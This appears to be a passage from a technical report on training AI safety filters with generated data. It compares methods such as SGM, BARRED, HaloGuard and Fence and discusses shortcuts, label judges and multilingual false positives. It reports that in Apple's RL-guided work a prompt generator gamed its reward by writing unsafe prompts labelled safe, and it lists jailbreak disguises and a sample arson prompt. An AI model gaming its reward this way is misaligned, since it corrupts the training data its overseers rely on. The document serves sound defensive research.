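5. Granite Guardian classifies the replies, and the pipeline keeps only the safe ones.

For some risks, open models couldn't easily write malicious questions. IBM's earlier pipeline, which didn't use the policy, returned harmless questions in these cases without any warning. The policy check made the shortage visible because few questions passed the third stage. IBM then put more human-supplied seeds in the prompt to provide some of the knowledge the model lacked.

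Licences also limited which generators IBM could use, because many developers forbid training other models on their models' output. The sample configuration uses Mixtral, an open-weight model.

The pipeline produces questions that invite violations, paired with replies that comply with the policy. These pairs are suitable for teaching an assistant how to respond, but a filter for answers would also need replies that break the policy, and a filter for questions would also need permitted questions. IBM reports that the third stage removed harmless questions whose wording resembled malicious ones. Those questions are useless for a stress test, but they are among the most valuable examples for teaching a filter to distinguish permitted questions from prohibited ones.

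### Why repeated prompts give near-duplicates

Suppose a developer prompts a model 1,000 times for "a cooking question whose answer might include pork". Each question is drawn independently from the same probability distribution, so an idea with probability p will appear about 1,000p times, and the chance that it never appears is (1 − p)^1000. If bacon at breakfast has a probability of 30%, the developer will get about 300 questions about it in slightly different words. A question about gelatine in marshmallows, with a probability of 0.1%, has a 37% chance of never appearing.

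Training a model to be a helpful assistant tends to make this worse. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this training concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred responses, which researchers call mode collapse. One cause is the human judgements used in the training. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer the answer that a base model is already more likely to give, even when both answers are equally correct. The model then learns to favour the typical answer even more.

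Mode collapse isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found models whose output was more varied than the data they were meant to imitate. Fine-tuning on that data could bring diversity closer to the target, whether the output had been too varied or not varied enough. But a team that starts from a written rule has no such data, so it can't fine-tune its generator this way.

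To reduce repetition, SGM uses many system prompts and eight generators. Each system prompt shifts the questions towards a different topic, and models from different developers are likely to produce different kinds of questions. Requesting ten questions at once also helps, because the earlier questions are in the model's context when it generates the later ones. The eight lists for one system prompt can still overlap, since each model generates its list without access to the others.

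Removing duplicates afterwards only partly helps, because it reduces the number of bacon questions without adding any about gelatine. Its effect also depends on how similar two questions must be to count as duplicates. The sample configuration in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* sets the similarity threshold at 1.0, the highest possible score, which would seem to remove only questions with identical wording.

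### An early case: the off-topic filter

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) addresses users who take an assistant outside its intended job, for example by getting a healthcare policy chatbot to write Python code. The team, at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, wanted a filter in place before an application launched, when there were no user messages to learn from. So it generated data, using random words to vary it.

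Chua and colleagues first wrote a description of the problem and its edge cases. They then had GPT-4o generate system prompts for business applications and, in the same response, on-topic and off-topic user messages for each one. This produced more than 2 million pairs of a system prompt and a user message. To vary them, the team changed the requested length, inserted random seed words into the generation prompt and rotated a set of real system prompts as examples. A seed word such as "harbour" might lead GPT-4o to generate a system prompt for a shipping-document assistant, which it would otherwise rarely produce.

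Refusals were less of an obstacle here than in SGM. A request for Python code is a violation only because of where the user sends it, so asking GPT-4o to write such a request should not trigger a refusal.

The team trained two small classifiers, one of which starts from a model with 33 million parameters. Unlike SGM's filter, they read the application's system prompt alongside each message. They learn what "off topic" means in general from the training data and get the particular application's scope from that prompt, so one filter can serve many applications.

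| Test data | Measure | Larger-context classifier | Other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,201 held-out pairs from GPT-4o | F1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak and harmless prompts | F1 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts | Recall | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Harmful prompts specific to Singapore | Recall | 0.86 | 0.74 |

When prompted directly for a verdict, GPT-4o mini also reached an F1 of 0.97 on the GPT-4o data. Its precision was 0.95, compared with 0.99 for both classifiers, so it blocked more legitimate messages.

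The task on JailbreakBench is also different, so the lower scores there don't isolate the gap between generated and real messages. Chua and colleagues treat harmful prompts as off topic for any reasonable business application and pair them with randomly chosen system prompts. The filters still performed well on messages from other generators, including Llama 3.1 405B, but all the tests of ordinary off-topic requests used messages written by a model. The agency has used the filters internally since September 2024, and the team planned to add real messages to the training data over time.

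### BARRED's dimensions

Random words vary the data, but the developer can't control what varies. In BARRED, Mazza and Levi instead have a model list the ways examples can differ and then draw from that list.

They give GPT-5-mini the rule and some unlabelled examples of the text that the filter will judge. The model proposes dimensions, meaning features of the text that affect whether it breaks the rule. For conversations, these must include ways in which a user might try to jailbreak the assistant. After removing dimensions that are too similar, Mazza and Levi ask the model to list "all reasonable" values of each one. For the pork rule, part of the result might look like this:

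| Dimension | Some possible values |
|---|---|
| Where the pork is | Main ingredient; garnish; gelatine or lard in a longer list |
| Who will eat the food | The user; a guest; nobody in particular |
| Form of the answer | Recipe; shopping list; restaurant suggestion |

To create an example, a program randomly picks a dimension, then one of its values, then a label. GPT-5-mini receives all three, with instructions to write a matching text that is a difficult case. For "gelatine" and "permitted", it might write a marshmallow recipe that uses agar, a seaweed product, and for "gelatine" and "violation", the usual recipe with gelatine. A panel of judge models then debates whether the label is correct. This repeats until the rule has 1,000 accepted examples.

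All three draws are uniform, so every dimension is equally likely to be chosen, and so is every value within a dimension. With m dimensions, each value in a dimension of n values is drawn with probability 1/(mn). If there are ten dimensions and 1,000 examples, each dimension gets about 100 examples. A dimension with five values then has about 20 examples of each value, while one with 25 values has about four of each. How often a case appears in training therefore depends partly on how many values the model happened to list for its dimension. Gelatine would still appear much more often than under repeated prompting.

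The values that Mazza and Levi print are specific. One of their rules applies when a user repeats the same message three times. One value for that rule is a message that replaces a word with its opposite, such as "Does adding more legs decrease the potential payout?" after the same question with "increase" (a "leg" is one part of a combined bet). The two messages look almost identical but ask different things, so they shouldn't count as repeats. A model given only a general request for violations and non-violations would probably rarely produce such a case.

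Uniform draws can also produce combinations that make little sense. For example, one value for the rule against disclosing employees' GPS locations is coordinates with no link to any individual, and a text with that value probably could not break the rule. GPT-5-mini marks whether each value suits a violation, a permitted example or both, but the published algorithm draws the label without using that information.

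Even a sensible combination can produce an unsuitable conversation. In one case, the draw paired this value with "permitted", and GPT-5-mini wrote a conversation in which the assistant gives the exact coordinates of three named technicians. Both judge models rejected it. On its second attempt, GPT-5-mini had the assistant decline to give the technicians' locations and offer the coordinates of two service centres instead.

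### Verbalized sampling

BARRED uses verbalized sampling to list the values of each dimension. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for a joke about coffee, which tends to return the most typical one. Asking for five jokes with their probabilities returns a list that includes less likely ones, and a program can then draw from the list according to those probabilities. Mazza and Levi also ask for a probability with each value but draw uniformly, so a rare value appears as often as a common one in the same dimension. Uniform sampling suits a filter that needs training on unusual cases, but the mix of examples won't resemble real traffic.

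The probabilities themselves may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for every answer at once. The figures below show coverage of the possible answers to simple questions when models could give up to 100 answers.

| Model and prompt format | Plain request | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions in the user prompt | 92.4% | 93.8% |
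| Llama 8B, instructions in the system prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, instructions in the user prompt | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o, instructions in the system prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |

Asking for probabilities helped in three cases and hurt in one, and for GPT-4o the prompt format had a much larger effect than asking for probabilities did. The original verbalized-sampling prompt corresponds to the system-prompt rows. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* concludes that verbalized sampling does about as well as the plain request, or worse. BARRED's prompt already calls for all reasonable values, so much of the prompt's benefit may come from having the model make a list.

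### How many values are enough

Mazza and Levi tested whether more values give a better filter. They generated training data from randomly chosen subsets of the values, repeated this five times for each subset size, and measured the accuracy of the resulting filters. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of values. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 values to 20 adds as much accuracy as going from 20 to 40, so each additional value adds less. Mazza and Levi conclude that a moderate number of well-chosen values captures most of a task.

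They also measured coverage, counting a test example as covered if a language model rated at least one value's relevance to it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage also rose with the number of values and then flattened. Some of this follows from the definition, because adding a value can't reduce coverage. Simple probability would also predict the flattening. If each value had an independent 10% chance of covering a given example, ten values would cover 65% of the examples, 20 would cover 88% and 40 would cover 99%.

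The accuracy curve is therefore the stronger evidence, since the method doesn't guarantee that more values will produce a more accurate filter. The curve supports the idea that variety in the training data matters, but it can't show whether the model's list omits an important kind of case, because every subset comes from that list. For example, if GPT-5-mini's list omitted gelatine, adding more values from it wouldn't help the filter with marshmallows.

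### What people still supply

These methods remove most of the work of collecting and writing examples, but each still depends on some human input.

| Method | What people supply |
|---|---|
| SGM | The rule, the meta-prompts and a review of the generated system prompts |
| Off-topic filter | A description of the problem and its edge cases, and real system prompts as examples |
| BARRED | A task description and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples |
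| Granite.Trust | A policy with lists of forbidden and permitted content, and seed questions |

Chua and colleagues call their method "data-free", although it uses real system prompts. What it doesn't need is a collection of user messages.

The unlabelled examples in BARRED can be generated or taken from existing data. For the rules on repetition and GPS locations, Mazza and Levi generated ten customer-service conversations on arbitrary topics, so those filters needed no real conversations. For the other two tasks, they took 30 plans and 20 health texts from the benchmarks that also supplied test examples, so the generator could copy the format and style of the test data. A company without samples of its own traffic might get weaker results, at least when its users write in an unusual style.

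SGM uses the same meta-prompts for every rule, so adding a rule requires only a sentence or two and a review. If each of the 17 rules has about 17 system prompts, reviewers have roughly 290 short texts to read, which is perhaps a day's work. Reading all 216,062 responses at one a minute would take one person about 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

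## Harmless look-alikes, hard cases and realistic wording

A filter trained on varied examples can still learn the wrong rule, because it will use any feature that predicts the labels, including features the specification doesn't mention. Machine-learning researchers call these shortcuts, and generated data can easily contain two. If the violations share vocabulary that the permitted examples lack, the filter may flag any text that uses it. The filter may also flag text that sounds machine-written if a model wrote the violations and people wrote the permitted examples.

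### How a filter comes to flag a word

Suppose the training set for the pork rule has 500 answers that break it and 500 that keep it. The word "bacon" appears in 400 of the violations but in only 10 of the permitted answers, because most permitted answers are about pasta or soup. A filter could fit most of this data just by flagging every answer that contains "bacon", which would catch 80% of the violations and wrongly flag 2% of the permitted answers. In use, that filter would also flag "Carbonara is often made with bacon, so try smoked mushrooms instead", which the rule allows.

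Now suppose the developer adds a permitted answer containing "bacon" for each of those 400 violations. The word then appears in 400 violations and 410 permitted answers, so on its own it is almost useless for predicting the label. To fit the data, the filter has to use something else, such as whether the answer recommends the bacon or replaces it.

### HaloGuard's pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies this idea to user prompts, for every harmful subcategory in its constitution. In a single call, a model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin. The twin keeps the topic, the register (the level of formality) and as much of the vocabulary as possible, but the user wants something different. For the entry on accelerants, a pair might look like this:

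- Harmful: "which accelerant burns down a garage without leaving traces"
- Harmless: "which accelerants leave traces after a garage fire, got my fire investigator exam monday"

Astroware also prepared an outline of harmless content for each harmful subcategory. Each outline takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or clinical work, and names four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. A search-based check found errors in about 3% of these references, and Astroware corrected them. If a subcategory has no outline, the program that builds the dataset stops with an error.

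A twin is only useful if it is harmless, so the generator has instructions to write it from the viewpoint of someone detecting, preventing or studying the harm. A request for working instructions counts as harmful even if the user presents it as fiction or history. A later check rejects or rewrites any twin that amounts to such a request.

Training on pairs can also teach the filter a new shortcut. If the harmless examples all sound scholarly, the filter may learn to treat words like "forensic" or "statute" as signs that a request is safe, and an attacker could add those words to a harmful request. HaloGuard's pipeline partly guards against this by adding the same disguises to both harmful and harmless examples, including roleplay, claims of authority, research pretexts, code blocks and encodings such as Base64.

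Astroware keeps each harmful prompt and its harmless twin, along with their variants and translations, on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a test prompt could share its topic and much of its wording with a prompt in the training set.

### The harmless majority

The finished corpus has 1,259,451 records.

| Type of prompt | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
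| Harmless, near the boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Broadly harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by nearly two to one. The harmless prompts near the boundary, including the twins, are meant to reduce false positives on questions about sensitive subjects, such as how to defend a network against malware.

The broadly harmless prompts address a different fault. A filter may flag an ordinary message for its aggressive tone or odd formatting, even though it is unrelated to any forbidden topic. Many of the prompts are deliberately tricky, such as innocent roleplay requests that resemble jailbreaks. Astroware argues that a filter trained on too little ordinary text can score well on benchmarks of harmful prompts and still block too many harmless messages in use.

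### Languages on both sides

A language can become a shortcut, just as a word can. An early version of HaloGuard's pipeline translated only the harmful prompts, so text in another script was a strong sign of harm. The resulting filter classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The released version translates both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair into 46 languages.

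This only partly solved the problem. The table shows the smaller model's false positive rate for each language group and the share of that group's training data that is harmful.

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% |
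| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% |

The filter now does about as well on Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script text as on English in this test, so an unfamiliar script alone no longer triggers it. But it still flags about two thirds of harmless prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups.

Astroware attributes the false positives in these two groups to their having the smallest shares of harmful training data. Its own figures contradict this, since the three other non-English groups have smaller shares and far fewer false positives. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a filter flag too little than too much.

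The table's two worst figures, for Indic and Southeast Asian languages, may each come from a single language. Astroware describes these results as separate from its test on PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark in 17 languages. But weighting the group figures by the number of PolyGuardPrompts languages in each group reproduces Astroware's overall averages for false positives and F1, which suggests that the results come from the same test. The benchmark's only Indic language is Hindi, and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai.

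### Using and mentioning harmful language

Astroware hasn't published a version of HaloGuard trained without the twins, so its results don't show how much the twins help. The closest evidence is IBM's *When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), which describes a social bias filter that had far too many false positives.

The team had trained the filter on four datasets that people had written or curated. Its errors came mainly from a failure to distinguish using a harmful statement from mentioning one, though the team first suspected the long, evasive answers of Llama 2, the chat model they were checking. "Left-handed people are dishonest" uses the claim, while "It isn't accurate to say that left-handed people are dishonest" mentions the claim to reject it. Many of Llama 2's answers had the second form, and the filter flagged them even though they corrected a prejudice.

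To fix this, Nagireddy and colleagues had Mixtral create a taxonomy of about 50 social biases, then write a biased and an unbiased statement about each one in the same response. After removing duplicates, they had just over 300,000 statements. They describe the pairs as examples of use and mention, which is only loosely true. For example, one biased statement says that people with schizophrenia can't be trusted, and its partner says that they may hear voices but can still be trustworthy. The partner doesn't quote the prejudice, so it is closer to a HaloGuard twin than to a strict mention.

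The test set contained 5,198 pieces of hate speech, each with a reply written to counter it.

| Training data | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Curated datasets | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Curated datasets plus about 1,000 generated examples | 70.6% | 4.0% |
| About 1,000 generated examples | 43.3% | 9.4% |
| Full generated set | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Cascade of the first and fourth filters | 32.7% | 8.3% |

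Training on the full generated set instead of the curated data more than halved the false positives without missing more hate speech. Training on 1,000 generated examples alone also made a large difference, but mixing them with the curated data helped much less, probably because the curated examples far outnumbered them. No version of the experiment used unpaired generated data, so some of the gain may come from other differences between the datasets.

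The cascade runs the curated-data filter first and passes anything it flags to the filter trained on generated data. It flags a text only if both filters do, so it can't have more false positives or fewer misses than either filter alone. Nagireddy and colleagues nevertheless take its lower false positive rate as a sign that the curated data adds something useful. The cascade's false positive and miss rates average 20.5%, no better than the 20.4% for the generated-data filter alone.

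A false positive rate above 30% is still high, although this test is unusually hard because every harmless text is a reply to hate speech. Meta's Llama Guard, a model more than 60 times larger, wrongly flagged 9.3% of the replies and missed 5.4% of the hate speech.

A much newer filter has the same weakness. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested their Polish safety classifier on deliberately tricky cases. Its hate detector was right only 48% to 61% of the time on replies that quoted or referred to hate speech to oppose it.

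### When the violations sound machine-written

Suppose a bank wants to keep its cash-management chatbot on topic. It has logs full of harmless questions from real users but few off-topic ones, so it has a model write those. The training data and later traffic might look like this:

| Message | Source | Correct verdict | Verdict from style alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cant see fridays wire" | Training, real | Allow | Allow |
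| "Could you please recommend an itinerary for a weekend in Rome?" | Training, generated | Flag | Flag |
| "whats the arsenal score" | Later traffic | Flag | Allow |
| "Could you please explain how to approve a pending payment?" | Later traffic | Allow | Flag |

A filter that used only punctuation and politeness would classify both training messages correctly and both later ones incorrectly. As with SGM's test set, a validation set built the same way as the training set wouldn't reveal the fault.

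HaloGuard reduces this risk by generating both harmful and harmless prompts and by imitating real ones. Before each call to the generator, the pipeline retrieves a style anchor, which is a real or benchmark prompt on a similar topic. The generator copies the anchor's length, tone and everyday wording. The harmful prompt and its harmless twin share this style, so the style doesn't reveal the label.

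Models tend to write more than requested. Astroware sorts prompts into length bands and found that output is usually about one band too long, so it shifts its requests towards shorter bands. It also has a model rewrite some of the prompts to sound more human. Translation can undo this by turning slang into formal prose, so the translating model must first state the tone of the original and then preserve it.

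HaloGuard still uses some curated material through its anchors. Its list of anchors and hard examples includes 87,214 records from WildGuard, ToxicChat and two versions of Aegis, all public safety datasets. Astroware says it used only the training splits of its benchmark sources, but it also evaluates HaloGuard on the test splits of these four datasets. The generated prompts may therefore share a style with the test prompts, which could help the filter's scores on those tests. Astroware reports no comparison of HaloGuard trained with and without the anchors.

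### Fence's loop

*Fence*, a method from JPMorgan Chase, starts from data like the bank's. All of its real training examples are harmless and all of its generated ones are unsafe, so any trace of machine writing predicts the label perfectly. Fence tries to remove those traces by revising the generator's prompt:

1. A generator writes unsafe queries, using a description of what the filter should catch and a sample of real queries.
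2. A second language model, the discriminator, receives one real query and one generated query. It decides which is which from the language alone and explains its choice.
3. The system summarises the explanations into features that gave the generated queries away and features that made them convincing.
4. An optimizer rewrites the generator's prompt to produce fewer features of the first kind and more of the second.

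If the discriminator detects that generated queries all begin with "Could you please", for example, the next prompt might specify blunt fragments. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the optimizer identifies little left to improve. The loop is modeled on generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, but it changes only the text of a prompt.

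The discriminator could also take a shortcut, identifying the generated query by its harmful content instead of its language. When the JPMorgan team let the system revise the discriminator's prompt too, the first revision stated that real data is safe and synthetic data is harmful. Feedback based on that prompt would push the generator towards harmless queries, which would then enter the training set labelled as unsafe. The team therefore kept the discriminator's prompt fixed.

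Fence includes an ablation that compares filters trained on data from the full loop with those trained on data from a single pass through the generator. The test queries were all real and labeled by people. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for unsafe and safe queries. The last row is calculated from the make-up of the test sets.

| Filter | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Prompt injection: macro F1 | Prompt injection: accuracy |
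|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.45 | 73% | 0.86 | 92% |
| Full loop | 0.66 | 76% | 0.92 | 95% |
| Never flags anything | 0.44 | 77% | 0.45 | 80% |

On the off-topic task, the single-pass filter was hardly better than no filter, and the loop made it useful, though still not good. The gain on prompt injection was smaller. The off-topic test had only 200 queries, 46 of them off topic, and *Fence* doesn't report repeated runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper also doesn't test the simpler remedy of generating some of the harmless queries too.

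### Other evidence on realistic wording

Developers can also generate examples freely and then discard those least like real text. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) tried this at Apple in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and kept only generated prompts whose embeddings were close enough to that of a real prompt. On ToxicChat, a benchmark drawn from real chatbot conversations, F1 was 0.77 with the filtered data, compared with 0.55 for a million unfiltered examples. The real prompts also came from ToxicChat, so the filtering favoured its topics as well as its style.

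Górski and colleagues matched the style of their training data to their benchmark by hand. The benchmark consisted of commands, such as "Write how...", while most of the training data consisted of statements, so they used a model and templates to produce harmful prompts phrased as commands. Removing all the generated data, about 5% of the training set, lowered macro F1 on the benchmark from 0.633 to 0.472. Some of that drop must come from losing examples of rare categories, since the generated prompts supplied about 40% of the self-harm examples.

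The matching may also have caused false positives. All the generated commands were harmful, so the classifier may have learned to treat commands as suspicious. On a set of Polish chatbot prompts, it wrongly flagged 35.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 5.5% of safe texts from its own validation data. Another Polish classifier flagged 19.7% of the same harmless prompts. However, the prompts were machine-translated, and some of their labels may be wrong.

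### Rewarding a generator for hard cases

HaloGuard's constitution and BARRED's dimensions specify in advance which cases are likely to be hard. Ilin and colleagues instead used their classifier's errors to find hard cases. They began with a 300-million-parameter classifier trained on three public safety datasets, so their method doesn't start from a specification alone.

The measure of difficulty is the classifier's loss on an example, −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the correct label. If the correct label is "unsafe", the loss is 0.11 when the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it gives 0.1.

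Ilin and colleagues first discarded the 20% of training examples with the highest loss, since many of those were probably outliers or errors. From the rest, they kept the examples with above-average loss, which they considered hard but learnable. They fine-tuned an uncensored Dolphin model on these examples, had it write 10,000 new prompts, and trained the classifier further on those prompts.

They then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes text, receives a score and adjusts to score higher. They used the classifier's loss as the score, so the generator scored higher for prompts that the classifier got wrong. The training algorithm compared each score with the batch average and penalised the generator for changing too much from its previous version. With algorithms that constrained it less, the generator soon collapsed into repeated phrases and strings of symbols.

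The results below are for the ToxicChat test set.

| Classifier | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new prompts | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With prompts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With prompts after reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| With prompts after a second round | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator on hard examples improved AUPRC but lowered F1, which suggests that the classifier ranked prompts better but its threshold fit less well. On three other benchmarks, F1 rose by 2 to 3.5 points. Reinforcement learning did not improve performance on ToxicChat, and a second round clearly made performance worse.

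When Ilin and colleagues read the generated prompts, they found that the generator had learned to exploit how prompts were labeled. Each label came from the instruction, so anything written in response to "write a safe prompt" counted as safe. The generator could therefore earn a high score by responding with an unsafe prompt, which the classifier would correctly call unsafe and the system would count as the classifier's mistake. One supposedly safe prompt asked for a way to manipulate people into thinking that something was happening.

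The fine-tuning step had avoided much of this by discarding the examples with the highest loss, which tend to include more wrong labels. Reinforcement learning had no such filter and gave the highest rewards for those examples. A safer reward would count only prompts whose labels an independent judge had confirmed, much as BARRED checks the label of each difficult example before using it.

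## Labelling the examples with model judges

Generated text doesn't always match its intended label. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) found this in *STAR* while building a detector for health advice at IBM. They wanted training text that read like a language model's output, so they took texts already labelled as health advice, had Llama 3.1 8B guess a question that each text might answer, and had the same model answer that question. By the labels they later assigned, only 38% of the 6,147 new texts still contained health advice. For one passage about acne treatment, the model guessed the question "What is the best diet for me?"

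A model asked directly for a certain kind of example may not produce it. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had a model write refusals with specific faults, such as a judgemental tone. They used other models to check that each refusal had the requested fault, and sampled again if it didn't. SGM and BARRED also use models as judges, but they handle disagreement between judges differently.

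### SGM's rubrics and judges

Task T6 in SGM starts with a rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means for one rule. GPT-4o writes the rubric from the rule, and people review it. Fatehkia and colleagues print the rubric for medical advice. In summary, its rule forbids diagnosing, prescribing and interpreting medical data, and requires a disclaimer when a question goes beyond general health information.

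| Score | Medical content | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagnoses a condition, prescribes treatment or interprets test results | None |
| 2 | Implies a condition or suggests a specific treatment | Vague |
| 3 | Comes close to diagnosing or prescribing | Unclear or easy to miss |
| 4 | General health information only | Clear, but could urge a consultation more strongly |
| 5 | General health information only | Clear, and strongly urges a consultation |

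The two criteria rise together across the rubric's scale, so no score fits an answer that prescribes a dose but includes a prominent disclaimer. The rubric is also stricter than the rule. An answer that recommends regular sleep without a disclaimer would probably comply with the rule, but it can't get a 5 under the rubric. A filter trained on these scores will learn the rubric's standard.

Three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma 2 27B and Command R+, then act as judges. Each receives the rule, the rubric, the question and the answer, and must briefly explain its rating before giving it. If the exchange has nothing to do with the rule, the judge returns "NA" (not applicable), which counts as a 5 in training. The average of the three scores becomes the label.

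The judges score each response against all 17 rules, including the 16 it wasn't written for. With 216,062 responses, this comes to about 3.7 million judgements per judge, or 11 million for the panel. This gives each rule far more training data. Generation produced about 12,700 responses per rule on average, but the final dataset for East Asian values has about 132,000 in English.

### A split panel on pork

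Suppose the rubric for "Responses must not recommend pork" gives 1 to an answer built around pork, 3 to one that offers pork as an option, and 5 to one that recommends no pork. The scores below are invented, but they follow SGM's procedure.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full English breakfast with bacon and black pudding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Carbonara with either pancetta or mushrooms | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
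| Marshmallows made with gelatine | 1 | 5 | NA | 3.7 |
| How to approve a bank payment | NA | NA | NA | 5.0 |

The judges disagree about the marshmallows because the rule doesn't mention gelatine, and Judge C decides that a rule about pork doesn't apply to sweets. Since NA counts as 5, the label is (1 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 3.7. Three judges who agreed on a mild fault and gave scores of 4, 4 and 3 would produce the same label, so the average doesn't show whether the judges disagreed.

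The treatment of NA can also decide whether an answer is flagged. On safety benchmarks, Fatehkia and colleagues flagged answers that their larger filter scored below 3.5. At that threshold, a filter that had learned the marshmallow label exactly would not flag the recipe. If the average left out Judge C, the label would be 3 and the filter would flag it.

Counting NA as 5 makes sense for the bank payment, because a pork filter should pass text about banking. It also supplies many unrelated examples that nobody has to write. The risk comes from answers whose connection to the rule is easy to miss.

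### BARRED's debate

In BARRED, a generator supplies an example x, its target label y and reasoning r for y. An "advocate" model then argues for y and never changes its position, while a panel of judges decides whether y is right. BARRED requires the judges to agree rather than averaging their verdicts, and it rewrites the example if they disagree.

After round t, let χᵢ be 1 if judge i chooses the label y and 0 if it chooses the other label. With k judges and at most T rounds, the debate accepts the example if, after some round t ≤ T:

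χ₁ + χ₂ + … + χₖ = k

Mazza and Levi use two judges and two rounds, so both judges must choose the target label in the same round. The generator, the advocate and the judges are all GPT-5-mini, but one judge is told to be lenient about what meets the criterion and the other to be strict. In the second round, each judge reads the other agents' arguments and is reminded not to give way automatically.

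In one debate, the generator wrote an explanation of how adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response, work in flu vaccines. The target label was "no health advice". The lenient judge first classified the text as advice. After the advocate and the strict judge argued that it contained no recommendation, the lenient judge changed its verdict and the example was accepted.

Another debate concerned the rule about messages repeated three times. The target label was "no repetition", and GPT-5-mini wrote a conversation in which the user asks whether adding legs to a bet increases the payout, whether adding them decreases it, and whether removing them decreases it. One judge accepted the label, while the other called the three questions rephrasings of one idea. In the second round each judge switched to the other's position, so they still disagreed and the example was rejected.

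The generator then received the dissenting judge's objection and rewrote the conversation with the same dimension value and target label. It kept two of the questions about legs and replaced the third with one about cashing out a bet early. This settles the label, because two similar messages can't break a rule about three similar messages. But the example is now easy and no longer teaches the filter that a question and its opposite are different messages.

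Something similar happened with an answer about conjunctivitis, an eye infection. The judges disagreed over whether describing the symptoms of each type counted as health advice, and the rewrite removed most of the symptoms. Rewriting can therefore remove the hard cases that BARRED sets out to generate. It can also fix real mistakes. In a third case, a supposedly valid research plan relied on a Wikipedia programming interface that wasn't on its list of permitted tools. Both judges eventually rejected it, and the rewritten plan used only the listed tools.

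The data for checking research plans took 1,350 debates. In more than 30% of them, the judges did not agree with the target label from the start. If the run produced the planned 1,000 examples, about 350 debates, or 26%, ended in rejection. An example that still fails after a set number of rewrites is discarded.

### What BARRED's ablation measures

Mazza and Levi compared filters trained on debated data with filters trained on the generator's unchecked first drafts and filters trained on self-refined data, where a single model criticises and revises its own output. The figures are accuracies.

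| Training data | Human-made tests | Generated tests, checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| With debate and rewriting | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| No check | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Self-refinement | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Mazza and Levi don't say which task or filter produced these figures, and no filter in their main results has this pair of scores. The closest is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.85 and 0.98 on health advice. The ablation may therefore cover only one of the four tasks, and the benefit could be smaller on the others.

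The 27-point gap between debated and unchecked data is too large to be chance. The five-point difference between no check and self-refinement is less certain, because the human-made test sets have between 112 and 200 examples, so five points is only 6 to 10 verdicts. Mazza and Levi suggest that a model working alone reinforces its first judgement, which is plausible, but the generated tests show no difference between self-refinement and no check.

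The ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of the debate. Judges could reject examples in the debated data and a generator could rewrite them, while the unchecked data had neither step. Mazza and Levi didn't try having two judges vote once without an advocate, which would take less compute and might work nearly as well. The result is good evidence for checking generated labels, but it provides little evidence about whether the judges need to argue.

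### Random errors and repeated misreadings

Wrong labels do more damage when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the pork rule should flag marshmallows made with gelatine, and a judge has a 20% chance of mislabelling each such recipe, independently of the others. With three recipes in the training data, there is a 10% chance that most of the labels are wrong. With 11 recipes, the chance is about 1%. A filter with enough examples can therefore learn the right verdict from a judge that makes frequent but independent mistakes.

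Now suppose the judge doesn't account for the fact that gelatine usually comes from pigs. It passes every recipe containing gelatine, and adding more of these recipes only adds more wrong labels. The filter then learns to allow gelatine. As with shortcuts based on style, a test set made the same way won't reveal the problem.

The same distinction applies to graded scores. If a judge's scores for one kind of answer are off by b on average and have variance σ² around that average, the mean of n independent scores has an expected squared error of

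b² + σ²/n

More examples shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If the correct score for the marshmallows is 2 and the judge gives them 5 on average, the filter's target will be about 3 points too high no matter how many recipes the developer generates.

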